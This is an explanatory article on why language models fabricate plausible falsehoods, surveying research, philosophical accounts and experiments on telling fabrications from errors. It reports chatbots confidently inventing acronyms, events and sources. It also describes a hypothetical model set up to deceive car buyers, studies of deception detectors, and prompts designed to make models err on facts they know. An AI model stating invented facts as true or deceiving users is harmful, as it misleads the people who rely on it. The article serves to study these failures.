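# Fabrication by Language Models: How Systems Trained on Human Writing Invent Plausible Falsehoods, and How This Differs from Ordinary Error

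## What does it mean to say that a language model makes things up?

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models, and people ask them factual questions every day. Many of the answers are right, but some contain names, dates, quotations or book titles that correspond to nothing real, written in the same even tone as the rest.

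*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. On 11 November 2025 the group, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the letters. A diagram in the paper suggests that Kalai and colleagues had in mind the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

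So models can fabricate. One question to three chatbots is enough to establish that, and it establishes little else. It is harder to say why they do it, how often, and how a fabrication differs from the other errors a model makes. A model can repeat a popular myth from its training text, or slip on a sum, and neither is quite the same as inventing a fund. (Whether "lie", "bullshit" or "fiction" would be a better name for the invented fund is a further dispute.)

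### How a language model writes

Before a model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability falls on "Paris". After "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model whose training data did not include the date may spread its probability over the months of the year. In the next step, called sampling, the program draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

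By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of a whole answer is the product of the chances of its tokens:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and treats all months alike, and then all days. It writes "September" with probability 1/12 and, once "September" stands in the text, "10" with probability 1/30, so that "September 10" comes out about once in 360 tries. But if the model answers with a date at all, some date comes out every time, and on the screen it looks just like a date that the model had learned.

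Users and developers can adjust how the program draws each token. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes two common settings, temperature and top-p. Temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Three candidate tokens at 60, 30 and 10 percent move to about 78, 20 and 2 percent at T = 0.5, and to about 47, 33 and 19 percent at T = 2. With top-p, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and draws only from those. When the temperature is near zero, the program picks the most likely token practically every time, which makes the output repeatable but does not make it true. If the most likely date is wrong, the model will give the same wrong date at every request.

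The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a huge body of human writing through the model and have it predict each next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave the token one chance in two and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. This measure does not depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for the general public, notes that statements in pretraining text are not labeled true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent language.

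A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. Given "What does PGGB stand for?", it may well continue with four more quiz questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on sample conversations, on people's ratings of competing answers, and on rewards for results such as a correct solution to a problem. They also use these later stages to reduce false answers, and Kalai and colleagues accept that several techniques have done so substantially. But the assistant still writes by drawing one token after another from a probability distribution.

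It is tempting to picture such a model as a store of facts, with an answer filed under each question. A database does work like that. A query for "PGGB" either finds a record or returns nothing, and the empty result is as definite as the record would have been. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations, and it keeps no separate record for each fact. What it learned about one acronym lies spread over parameters that also serve a great many other predictions. It can still be right nearly every time about facts that its training text repeats often, such as national capitals or Einstein's birthday. But when it has learned nothing about a question, the calculation does not come back empty. The probabilities still add up to 1 and some token still comes next. "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens, and it has to beat the other strings. Post-training can make it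 win more often, but the design contains no guarantee that it wins whenever it should. For publication titles, Kalai and colleagues remark, a neural network is less reliable than a database filled from the same training data. (Many chatbots can now search the web, which gives the model documents to work from. The model still writes the answer token by token.)

### What counts as making something up

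The PGGB answers are plausible, meaning that they look like right answers. "Perfect Guard Group Buy" has the correct initials and sounds like something a company might sell. A string of random letters would be just as wrong, but no one would believe it. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors in their mathematical analysis, and treat gibberish as a separate class.

An answer is unfounded when nothing in the user's input and nothing the model learned supports it. A fabrication is an unfounded, specific claim stated as fact. A model that picks "September 10" at random for a stranger's birthday has made the date up even if it happens to be correct. Fabrication can be hard to establish from outside, since few people can search the text a company used to train its model. Inconsistent answers are sometimes evidence of it, because it is hard to see how a model could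 have learned several conflicting answers to the same simple question. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. Asked for his birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Confident" describes the wording. Claude's reply began "PGGB most commonly stands for", which is how one introduces a fact. ChatGPT hedged somewhat by saying that the letters can mean different things depending on context, but that caution applies to acronyms in general and doesn't indicate that the model might have no information about this one. Confident wording also may not match the probabilities inside the model. A date that the model drew at odds of 1 in 360 can reach the reader as the unqualified statement "He was born on September 10."

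A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know, as in "I don't know what PGGB stands for; where did you come across it?" For questions with one right answer, OpenAI sorts replies into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and holds that an error is worse than an abstention. Abstention is still not good in itself, since a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would be useless even though it would never fabricate.

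Ideally, a model would abstain when it is unlikely to be right, which requires its probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match results. In the standard example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days when she announces a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she announces. Kalai and colleagues take this strict definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who introduced it in 1982, and compare it with a much weaker one, which requires only that her average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

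Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning without checking the conditions is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also does not measure fabrication, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly, with zero confidence in each answer, has no calibration error. If its answers were all correct and its confidence stayed at zero, its calibration error would be the largest possible.

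### How "hallucination" came to mean a false statement

Researchers usually call this "hallucination", a term that was at first close to praise. *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"*, an essay in Prospect magazine, traces the term to models of biological neurons in the 1970s and then to the computer scientist Eric Mjolsness, who worked on image recognition and generation in the mid-1980s.

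Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used "hallucinating" for a method of sharpening the tiny faces in surveillance footage. For each spot in the blurred face, their algorithm found the best match at that spot in a collection of sharp faces and used its fine detail as a guide for filling in the missing pixels. It could build a face of 96 by 128 pixels from a few frames of 12 by 16. The extra pixels, they wrote, "are, in effect, hallucinated". The output showed eyebrows and lips for which the input held almost no evidence, and on average it was closer to the true photograph than the result of ordinary smoothing. The method did worse on pictures of other things, mostly outdoor scenes. Baker and Kanade noted that their procedure added no new information. They still counted it as a benefit that someone who looked at the sharpened picture would say much more confidently whether they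 had seen the person before.

The unfavourable sense came later. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) describes how researchers took up the word for errors in image captioning and object detection, where a program reports objects that are not in the picture. By 2017 researchers were also describing machine translation systems whose output was fluent but unrelated to the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the original notion to this work in translation and omits the older use in computer vision. Such translations were rare when the source text was clean, so researchers had to provoke them. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) takes one definition based on this method from earlier work: if a slight change to the source sentence makes the translation far worse, the result counts as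 a hallucination.

Translations and summaries are both meant to be faithful to a source. Research on summarisation introduced a distinction, still in use, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Šekrst, a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the source gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that readers cannot check against the source, such as a remark that China has already begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, in the summary of an article that never mentions this. The remark may well be true, but it is still a fault because the summariser's task was to report the article.

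A person who asks a chatbot what PGGB stands for supplies no document, so the answer can be checked only against the world. With chatbots, "hallucination" therefore widened to cover fluent statements that are factually wrong. The older senses remain in use, and a sentence can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has just received a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, it replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. This reply is correct by the standard of general question answering, even though it contradicts the source and so fails the standard used for summarisation.

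After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the word "hallucination" spread well beyond computer science. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for the decade up to October 2023 and collected 333 papers that defined it in connection with language models. They found no agreed definition, and some of the definitions conflicted. They also report the objection from psychiatry that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, while a language model perceives nothing, and that the metaphor ties a software fault to the stigma of mental illness. "Confabulation", a popular replacement, also has medical associations. Maleki and colleagues consider "fact fabrication" one of the viable alternatives.

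Liu and colleagues try to combine the senses in one definition. They argue that anyone judging an output has to choose a reference world (a source document, a database, the real world), decide which part of it the model could see, and set a rule for conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that reference world. This settles the Holmes case, because the judge only has to specify which world counts. However, the definition does not separate inventing from repeating, because a false claim counts whether the model made it up or picked it up from its training text.

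It also misses some inventions, as one of their own examples shows. A model receives a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. It answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues mark the claims about the capital as false, so the answer as a whole counts as a hallucination. They mark the population figure as "unknown" because nothing in the reference world confirms or contradicts it. On its own, that figure would not count as a hallucination, although the model had no more support for it than for Freedstadt.

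## How does a fabrication differ from a mistake, a lie and a work of fiction?

Liu and colleagues miss the claim that Freedonia has two million inhabitants because they test only whether a claim is false. Another test is whether anything in the model's input or training supports the claim, and a claim can pass either test while failing the other.

A little-known person's birthday is a good example because it has one right answer and appears in few texts. A diagram in the research paper behind OpenAI's public summary lists several such birthdays, and gives Mia Holdner's as 1 April. Suppose that Holdner teaches piano in a small town, that the date is right, and that someone asks a chatbot with no web access for it.

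| | The model's input or training supports the claim | Nothing supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "1 April." The music school's website gives the date, and the model learned it. | "1 April." The model learned nothing about Holdner and drew the right date by luck. |
| **False** | "11 April." A concert programme misprinted the date, other pages copied it, and the model learned the misprint. | "23 August." The model learned nothing about Holdner and drew a wrong date. |

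The misprint is an imitative falsehood, a false claim that a model repeats because its training text contained it. The two answers on the right are fabrications, but anyone who looked up the one that is correct by luck would assume the model had learned it. Liu and colleagues would not count this lucky guess as a hallucination. An earlier definition that Šekrst cites would, because it covers any response that the source material cannot fully verify, even if parts of it happen to match the facts.

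Support comes in degrees. If a local newspaper once mentioned that Holdner turned sixty in April, then "some time in April" has support, but the day in "14 April" does not. OpenAI notes that bluffs are often too specific in this way, giving "September 30" where "some time in autumn" would have been honest. A page that the model processed only once in training may also have shifted its probabilities so little that the right date is barely more likely than the others. The line between the columns is therefore blurred, although many cases fall clearly on one side.

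### Five wrong dates

The chatbot that answers "11 April" is repeating an error in a concert programme. Its training worked as intended on the text it had, and whoever typed the programme made the mistake.

In a slip, the model has learned that Holdner's birthday is 1 April and gives that date when asked directly, but writes "1 May" when a user asks for the birthdays of twelve local musicians. Nothing supports 1 May, so the table alone would put the slip in the same cell as 23 August. To separate them, we also have to ask whether the right answer was available to the model. In some ordinary mistakes, the question itself contains everything needed to answer it. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

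With an invention, the model never had the right answer. It was given no text about Holdner's birthday, but it writes "23 August" anyway. Something similar probably happened when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, although OpenAI had told it to reply only if it knew.

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot would be a model that learned the date as 1 April but answers "8 June" because its operator has instructed it to mislead people who ask about Holdner. As in a slip, the right date is available to the model, but here the instruction causes the wrong answer.

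Suppose a user asks for a short story about a piano teacher called Mia Holdner whose family forgets her birthday, and the story puts the birthday on 12 November. That date has no more support than 23 August, but it is not an error, because nobody asked for the real one.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that a model's output can be judged true or false when it answers a fact-seeking prompt, such as a plain question about a matter of public record, but not when the user requested fiction. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT, "Could you describe the time when John Major fell in a pond?", although she knew of no such event in the former British prime minister's life. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, a misstep at the edge of a half-hidden pond, photographers, and a soaked but smiling Major. This is a fabrication because Fisher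 had asked about the past and ChatGPT presented the fall as an enduring moment in British political history. The same story would have been acceptable if she had asked for a comic sketch. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record, though other users could apparently still get the invented story.

### Intentions and role play

It is doubtful whether a language model has beliefs or purposes, and without them it cannot lie in the ordinary sense. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a way to keep the usual distinctions. People say false things in good faith, to deceive, or because they have a propensity to make things up. They argue that only the last applies directly to a chatbot, which has no beliefs or intentions of its own but can play a character that does. The operator's opening text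 describes a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would.

All three cases also apply to language models in a figurative sense. As an example of good faith, Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the reigning champions, it answers France, the 2018 winners. It is playing a truthful person whose information is as old as its training data, so its answer belongs beside the misprinted birthday in the table. As an example of deception, they imagine a model that a malicious operator has set up to sell cars to gullible buyers. To play the dishonest dealer well, the model has to mislead each buyer about what that buyer doesn't know, such as the car's age if the buyer knows only its mileage. They regard making things up as natural for a model that has had only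 pretraining.

Unlike an actor with a script, though, a chatbot does not start from one fixed character, and many characters may still fit the conversation so far. Shanahan and colleagues compare this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then guesses at it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot picks nothing, and just gives answers that fit the answers before. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, it names one that fits, and if the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different one that fits equally well. (The fix is easy, as Shanahan and colleagues point out: let the model write the object down in hidden notes at the start.)

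Regenerating a reply also gives them a way to tell the three cases apart. Made-up answers should vary widely in meaning between attempts, while good-faith falsehoods should stay the same. Deceptive answers may also stay the same within one conversation, but they are liable to change depending on what the other person already knows. Someone can therefore expose the dealer by posing as each car buyer in turn.

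DeepSeek's three dates for Kalai fit the pattern. If a model guessed evenly among 365 days, three guesses would all match only about once in 133,000 trials. But a model that had learned nothing about Holdner could still put 80 percent of its probability on 1 January. It would then give that date three times running about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and the repeated answer would look like good faith. The answers about the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" also varied, even though the model had no missing fact to invent. So variation is useful evidence, but it can't tell the cases apart by itself.

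Role play explains the manner of a fabrication well, since a knowledgeable person would have a date to give and the model continues in that person's voice. It explains less well why the model doesn't abstain. Shanahan and colleagues themselves observe of the World Cup answer that a helpful and knowledgeable person who didn't know would admit it, so a model that played the part well would too. Their paper also deals with models before post-training, and they consider it unclear how well the metaphor applies after it.

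It may be impossible to tell a model that is deceiving from one that is playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares role-playing models to actors and novelists, who knowingly say false things and expect their audience to understand that. Tests for deception often give the model a role with some reason to mislead. When the researchers asked several models how plausible such prompts were, using a collection called MASK, the larger and newer models generally described most of the settings as unconvincing. The researchers treat this evidence as provisional. If it holds up, a false answer in such a test may be closer to fiction than to a lie.

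### Indifference to the truth

A guest at a party who is asked for Holdner's birthday might say "Oh, August, she's such a Leo" without having any idea. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter deceives people about "his enterprise", in a passage quoted by Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. He seems to be informing them but is doing something else. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and it may well be. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who declares that it is the people who make this town so wonderful.

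The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this to ChatGPT in 2024. They define bullshit, in a passage Fisher quotes, as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his aims, and "soft" if he doesn't. They argue that if ChatGPT has no attitudes at all, it has none towards the truth, so everything it writes is at least soft bullshit. They are more tentative about whether it produces hard bullshit, which would require something like an intention.

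This explains why a model states an invented date and a learned one in the same assured tone. But the label also applies to correct answers. A model that learned Holdner's birthday from the school's website and gives it correctly is bullshitting on this account just as much as one that made the date up, so the label doesn't help a reader tell the two apart.

Fisher agrees with the comparison in spirit but objects to the argument for it. Even if indifference can be just the absence of an attitude, bullshitting requires a speaker, and she notes that speaking is normally thought to require intentions. Wind that makes a "shhh" in the trees has no attitude to the truth either, but it isn't bullshitting. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without reference to mental states, as producing a claim in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the claim is true. A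 model that simply predicts text does this by default, but developers could prevent it by having software compare a draft answer with reference texts before the user sees it, or by having the model retrieve documents and pass on what they state.

Fisher's standard is whether a check took place, even if the check failed or the sources were poor. If a chatbot with web access finds the concert programme and reports 11 April, it is wrong but not bullshitting. It would be bullshitting if it produced the same wrong date from its parameters without checking. This is a sensible way to judge a product's design, but it does not show whether the date had support, because in both cases the date came from the programme.

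Other philosophers have been more critical of the idea. Ethical Psychology (2025), a blog, reproduces the abstract of a paper whose author thinks recent accounts "jump too quickly" to the conclusion that language models are bullshitting. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy*, Routledge (2025) argues that Hicks, Humphries and Slater's case has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. He also argues that earlier replies, including Fisher's, did not fully engage with it on its own terms, and that talk of bullshit undermines efforts in education to reduce the harm these tools can do.

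The premise that language models are indifferent to truth is also dated. It fairly describes pretraining, which measures error the same way for true and false text. It fits less well for assistants that developers have also trained with rewards for correct answers, even though these assistants may still fabricate a birthday.

### Gaps in memory

The clinical comparison is to confabulation, which in neurology means giving false memories without intending to deceive. A patient with severe memory loss who has been in hospital for weeks may sincerely say that she was at work this morning. Her account resembles "23 August" in that it is fluent and specific, fills a gap, and is not meant to fool anyone. "Confabulation" also has an advantage over "hallucination" because it refers to what someone reports rather than what they perceive.

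But the patient has beliefs, and she has a past that she describes wrongly. She confabulates because a memory that used to work is damaged. The chatbot never had a memory of Holdner to lose, and nothing in it is damaged when it invents Holdner's birthday. It predicts the next token in the same way when it gives Einstein's birthday correctly. The analogy therefore describes the answer fairly well but explains its cause poorly. It also does not cover the misprint, which the model learned accurately.

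### Answers as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes much further than Fisher and treats everything a chatbot writes as a kind of fiction. He considers three standard accounts of how speech gets its meaning: through the right causal or social links between words and things, through a speaker's intention to communicate, or through conventions that the speaker follows and could have broken. He argues that chatbots meet none of these conditions, so their output is literally meaningless. Fisher disagrees, holding that the sentences have their conventional meanings. Yet a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something, and Mallory wants to explain how.

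Mallory's answer comes from Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players should imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the banana is a dagger within the play, regardless of what it was grown for. In his view, the words on the screen are a prop in a game in which somebody is answering the user's question. People can play such a game for its own sake or to learn about the real world. Someone who is told that Crotone lies in the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot in order to find the town. Mallory thinks a pocket calculator works in the same way. It has no intentions, but we can learn from the marks on its display because they reliably match the correct sums.

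This explains how people can talk to a program without being deluded about what it is. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could keep talking to it. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries at a character's death.

Mallory's theory also neatly explains what goes wrong in a fabrication. The user who requested the story about Holdner cares about the story, while the user who asked for her birthday is playing the game to learn a fact. When the chatbot writes "23 August", the game goes on as before, but there is no fact behind the answer. The theory does not show which answers have a fact behind them, however. That depends on how reliable the particular system is, and Mallory leaves a full theory of this to other work. If all output is fiction, calling the invented birthday "fiction"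 does not distinguish it from a learned one.

### Is there any deep difference?

Some people who build these systems doubt that fabrications differ in kind from a model's other output. In a post in December 2023, Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that hallucination is in a sense all that language models do. He called them "dream machines" because a prompt starts a dream that the training text shapes. Most of the time the result is useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it is false. Karpathy accepted that users want an assistant that gets its facts right, but he saw that as a task for the larger system around the model.

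Karpathy is right that a model has no separate mode for inventing things, but his view leaves out what the model had to go on. Whether a model learned Holdner's birthday or guesses it by luck, it produces "1 April" by repeatedly drawing tokens, but the draws come from very different distributions. If it learned the date well, it might put 95 percent of its probability on 1 April and be right 19 times out of 20. If it learned nothing, it might be right once in 365 times. People also use the same voice for remembering and for making things up, and we still distinguish between the two.

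OpenAI researchers raise a more technical version of the doubt. They write that "hallucinations need not be mysterious" because they arise as errors in sorting valid statements from invalid ones, a task that statisticians have studied for decades. Their diagram shows three such tasks. Language models have become good at spelling, so they rarely misspell a greeting. They count letters badly because they represent the task poorly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no amount of skill would let a model work out Holdner's from other people's.

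This makes the subject less mysterious but keeps the distinction, because the diagram separates errors that a better model would avoid from errors that a model could avoid only by having the missing fact or abstaining. The mathematics also assumes that the training text is entirely true, so no false answer can have support in it, and every false answer is therefore unfounded. This assumption rules out the table's example of the misprinted concert programme, though OpenAI acknowledges that real training text contains errors and half-truths. The lucky guess is still possible, but the framework doesn't count it as an error because it is true.

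### What the difference changes in practice

Suppose Holdner's nephew suspects that the chatbot has her birthday wrong and asks again in a fresh conversation. If the model learned the misprint, he will probably get 11 April again, and another company's chatbot may give him the same date if it was trained on the same pages. If the model invented the date, he will more likely get a different one. If the model made a slip, a plainer question may be enough to get 1 April.

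The remedies differ as well. Making the model more cautious does not fix the misprint, and a web search may turn up the concert programme. Someone has to find a better source, such as the birth register, and preferably correct the bad one. When the model invents a date, it needs a document that contains the real one, or it needs to say "I don't know". Neither remedy would help much with a slip, where the model already has the date and needs a better way to retrieve it, or with the deceptive chatbot, where the operator's instruction has to be removed.

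He could notice the error from outside more easily if it came from a source he can find. If he searches for "Mia Holdner" and "11 April", he finds the concert programme and can see that it disagrees with the school's website. A search for 23 August finds nothing, but this is only a weak warning sign because little about her is online. He could ask the chatbot for its source, but he would have to open it, because ChatGPT has also cited sources that do not exist, as Fisher notes. The short story needs no correction as long as people know that it is a story. If someone copies its birthday, 12 November, into a web page about local musicians, the next model may learn the wrong date from that page.

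A fabrication that happens to be true is the hardest to catch. The nephew would check it against the register, find that it was right, and perhaps rely on the same chatbot for his great-aunt's birthday.

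## Can an experiment tell a fabrication from an ordinary error?

Holdner's nephew tests the chatbot by asking his question again. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) turned this into an experiment in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in many different wordings with the same meaning. If the model answers any version correctly, it could reach the answer without outside help. If it answers none correctly, it probably lacks the answer or can't retrieve it.

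They use "hallucination" only for wrong answers that the model gives without expressing doubt. They put a wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1 May" in a separate class, because the expressed doubt gives the reader a reason to check it.

### One question in many forms

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, "What is the national animal of Greenland?" The question comes from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with verified answers. With an ordinary prompt, the model correctly answered "Polar bear". When the prompt began with "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

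Suppose the model answers "Arctic fox" at the start of Kim and colleagues' test. The researchers then vary three things:

- The wording. They use up to thirty paraphrases, which a language model wrote and which they checked for hints and changes of meaning.
- The instruction. Three versions ask for a bare answer, for instance "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." A fourth asks for the most likely answer but tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.
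- The decoding, meaning how the program draws tokens. It either takes the most likely token every time or samples at one of four combinations of temperature and top-p.

Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 450 combinations, and a fourth instruction raises the total to 600. If "polar bear" appears in any of the answers, the error is a semantic illusion. If it never appears but the model expresses doubt at least once, the case counts as expressed uncertainty. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation.

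The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, when people are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", they readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

A paraphrase could give the answer away, so Kim and colleagues computed how much each one changed the probability of the right answer:

ΔI = log P(right answer | paraphrase) − log P(right answer | original question)

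The values centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases added almost no information. Labels based on about ten paraphrases largely matched those based on all thirty, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore recommend using ten. Llama's answers matched word for word across decoding settings only 34 percent of the time, but the labels agreed 85 percent of the time.

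An error classed as a confabulation can be reclassified as a semantic illusion if another paraphrase produces the right answer, but a semantic illusion cannot be reclassified as a confabulation, because the right answer has already appeared. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on the share of answers the model cannot reach. They also concede that nobody can verify from outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge.

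### How many errors the models could undo

Kim and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, and the models had no documents to consult. With ten paraphrases, the wrong answers divided as follows:

| Instructions in the test | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
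|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask for a bare answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Almost nine in ten confabulations disappeared once a single instruction allowed the model to say it didn't know. This is good evidence that models often invent answers when their instructions leave them no other option.

But a user who allows "I don't know" could meet confident falsehoods more than 4 percent of the time. If a model answered "Arctic fox" in 599 combinations and "I don't know" in one, the case would still count as expressed uncertainty. The rule for semantic illusions is just as lenient. For half of those questions, Gemma gave the right answer in no more than 17 percent of the paraphrases, and Llama in no more than 13 percent. A user who rephrased the question once or twice would usually get another wrong answer.

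A model can also pass by luck if the test requires only one correct answer. Suppose a model has learned nothing about Holdner and picks her birth month at random for each of ten paraphrases. It will pick the correct month, April, at least once 58 percent of the time, since 1 − (11/12)¹⁰ = 0.58. Its first wrong answer would then count as a semantic illusion, although the model had no knowledge to recover. Showing that the paraphrases contain no hints doesn't rule this out. The problem is smaller for questions about surnames or book titles, which are much harder to guess by chance.

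A model that learned "11 April" from the misprinted concert programme may give that date under every paraphrase and never express doubt. Kim and colleagues' test would class this answer as a confabulation, even though the model didn't invent it. They suggest that confabulations come from missing or underlearned information, but their test can't distinguish a gap in what the model learned from a falsehood it learned well.

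The test can label a fabrication as a confabulation if all the model's answers are wrong, as a semantic illusion if at least one is right, or as expressed uncertainty if at least one states that the answer is unknown. The test directly measures how persistent an error is, but the source of the error still has to be inferred.

### Do the labels predict what will help?

The labels would still be useful if they predicted which errors a given remedy can fix. Kim and colleagues tested this on fourteen published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and asked the methods' inventors to run the experiments. Seven of the methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model's wording, the spread of its answers or its internal activity. Under the answer-only instructions, these seven corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only about 4 percent of the confabulations.

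The seven methods at first missed 34 percent of confabulations, against 36 percent of semantic illusions. But they missed 50 percent of the few confabulations that remained after the model was invited to say "I don't know". Because the model asserts these even with permission not to, a method that relies on signs of doubt has little to detect. The 50 percent is a rough average, since the standard deviation across the methods was 34 percentage points.

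The same methods gave their highest hallucination scores, on average, to answers labeled "expressed uncertainty". A detector can therefore look successful largely by flagging questions on which the model would express uncertainty if asked properly. For this reason, Kim and colleagues want researchers to report the three classes separately.

Different methods worked best on different errors. Methods based on the model's wording were best at spotting expressed uncertainty and worst at spotting confabulations. Methods that compare the meanings of repeated answers corrected the most semantic illusions. Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, those based on the model's internal activity did best on confabulations.

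Three other methods add knowledge from outside the model. They corrected only about 20 percent of confabulations, a smaller share than they corrected of semantic illusions, even though outside knowledge should be well suited to supplying a missing fact. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often did not contain that fact.

One could object that the main result is built into the definitions, because a confabulation is by definition an error that rewording doesn't fix. Kim and colleagues answer that the fourteen methods used only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels, and that the gap also appears with methods that don't reword anything. This answers only part of the objection, because if a model sometimes gets a question right, many kinds of intervention will produce the right answer. Some gap was therefore to be expected, though not necessarily a sevenfold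 one.

Few researchers drew these distinctions. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35 percent defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work. In 15 percent of the 91 papers, researchers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of them had never tried asking the question differently.

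### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

In 2024, Simhi and colleagues first identified which questions a model could consistently answer correctly, then tried to make it answer them incorrectly. They asked each question six times, once choosing the most likely token at each step and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers were right, they counted the fact as known. If all six were wrong, they attributed the errors to ignorance. They excluded questions that got a mix of right and wrong answers.

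They then changed the prompt for the known facts. Some versions included demands for accuracy, and some put the request in the voice of a particular kind of person. Another was full of typos and described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only half marks to pass a test. Another opened with a few wrong answers, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H. Across these versions the models got between 4 and 24 percent of the known facts wrong, and the highest error rates came after the wrong answers.

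The latest version of this work is *HACK*, by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025). It replaces the false examples with prompts that resemble ordinary requests and that human raters judged neutral. *HACK* tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another standard collection. Under these prompts, the models still got 4 to 11 percent of the known facts wrong, and the range across all settings was 3 to 14 percent. On facts that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 9 to 16 percent.

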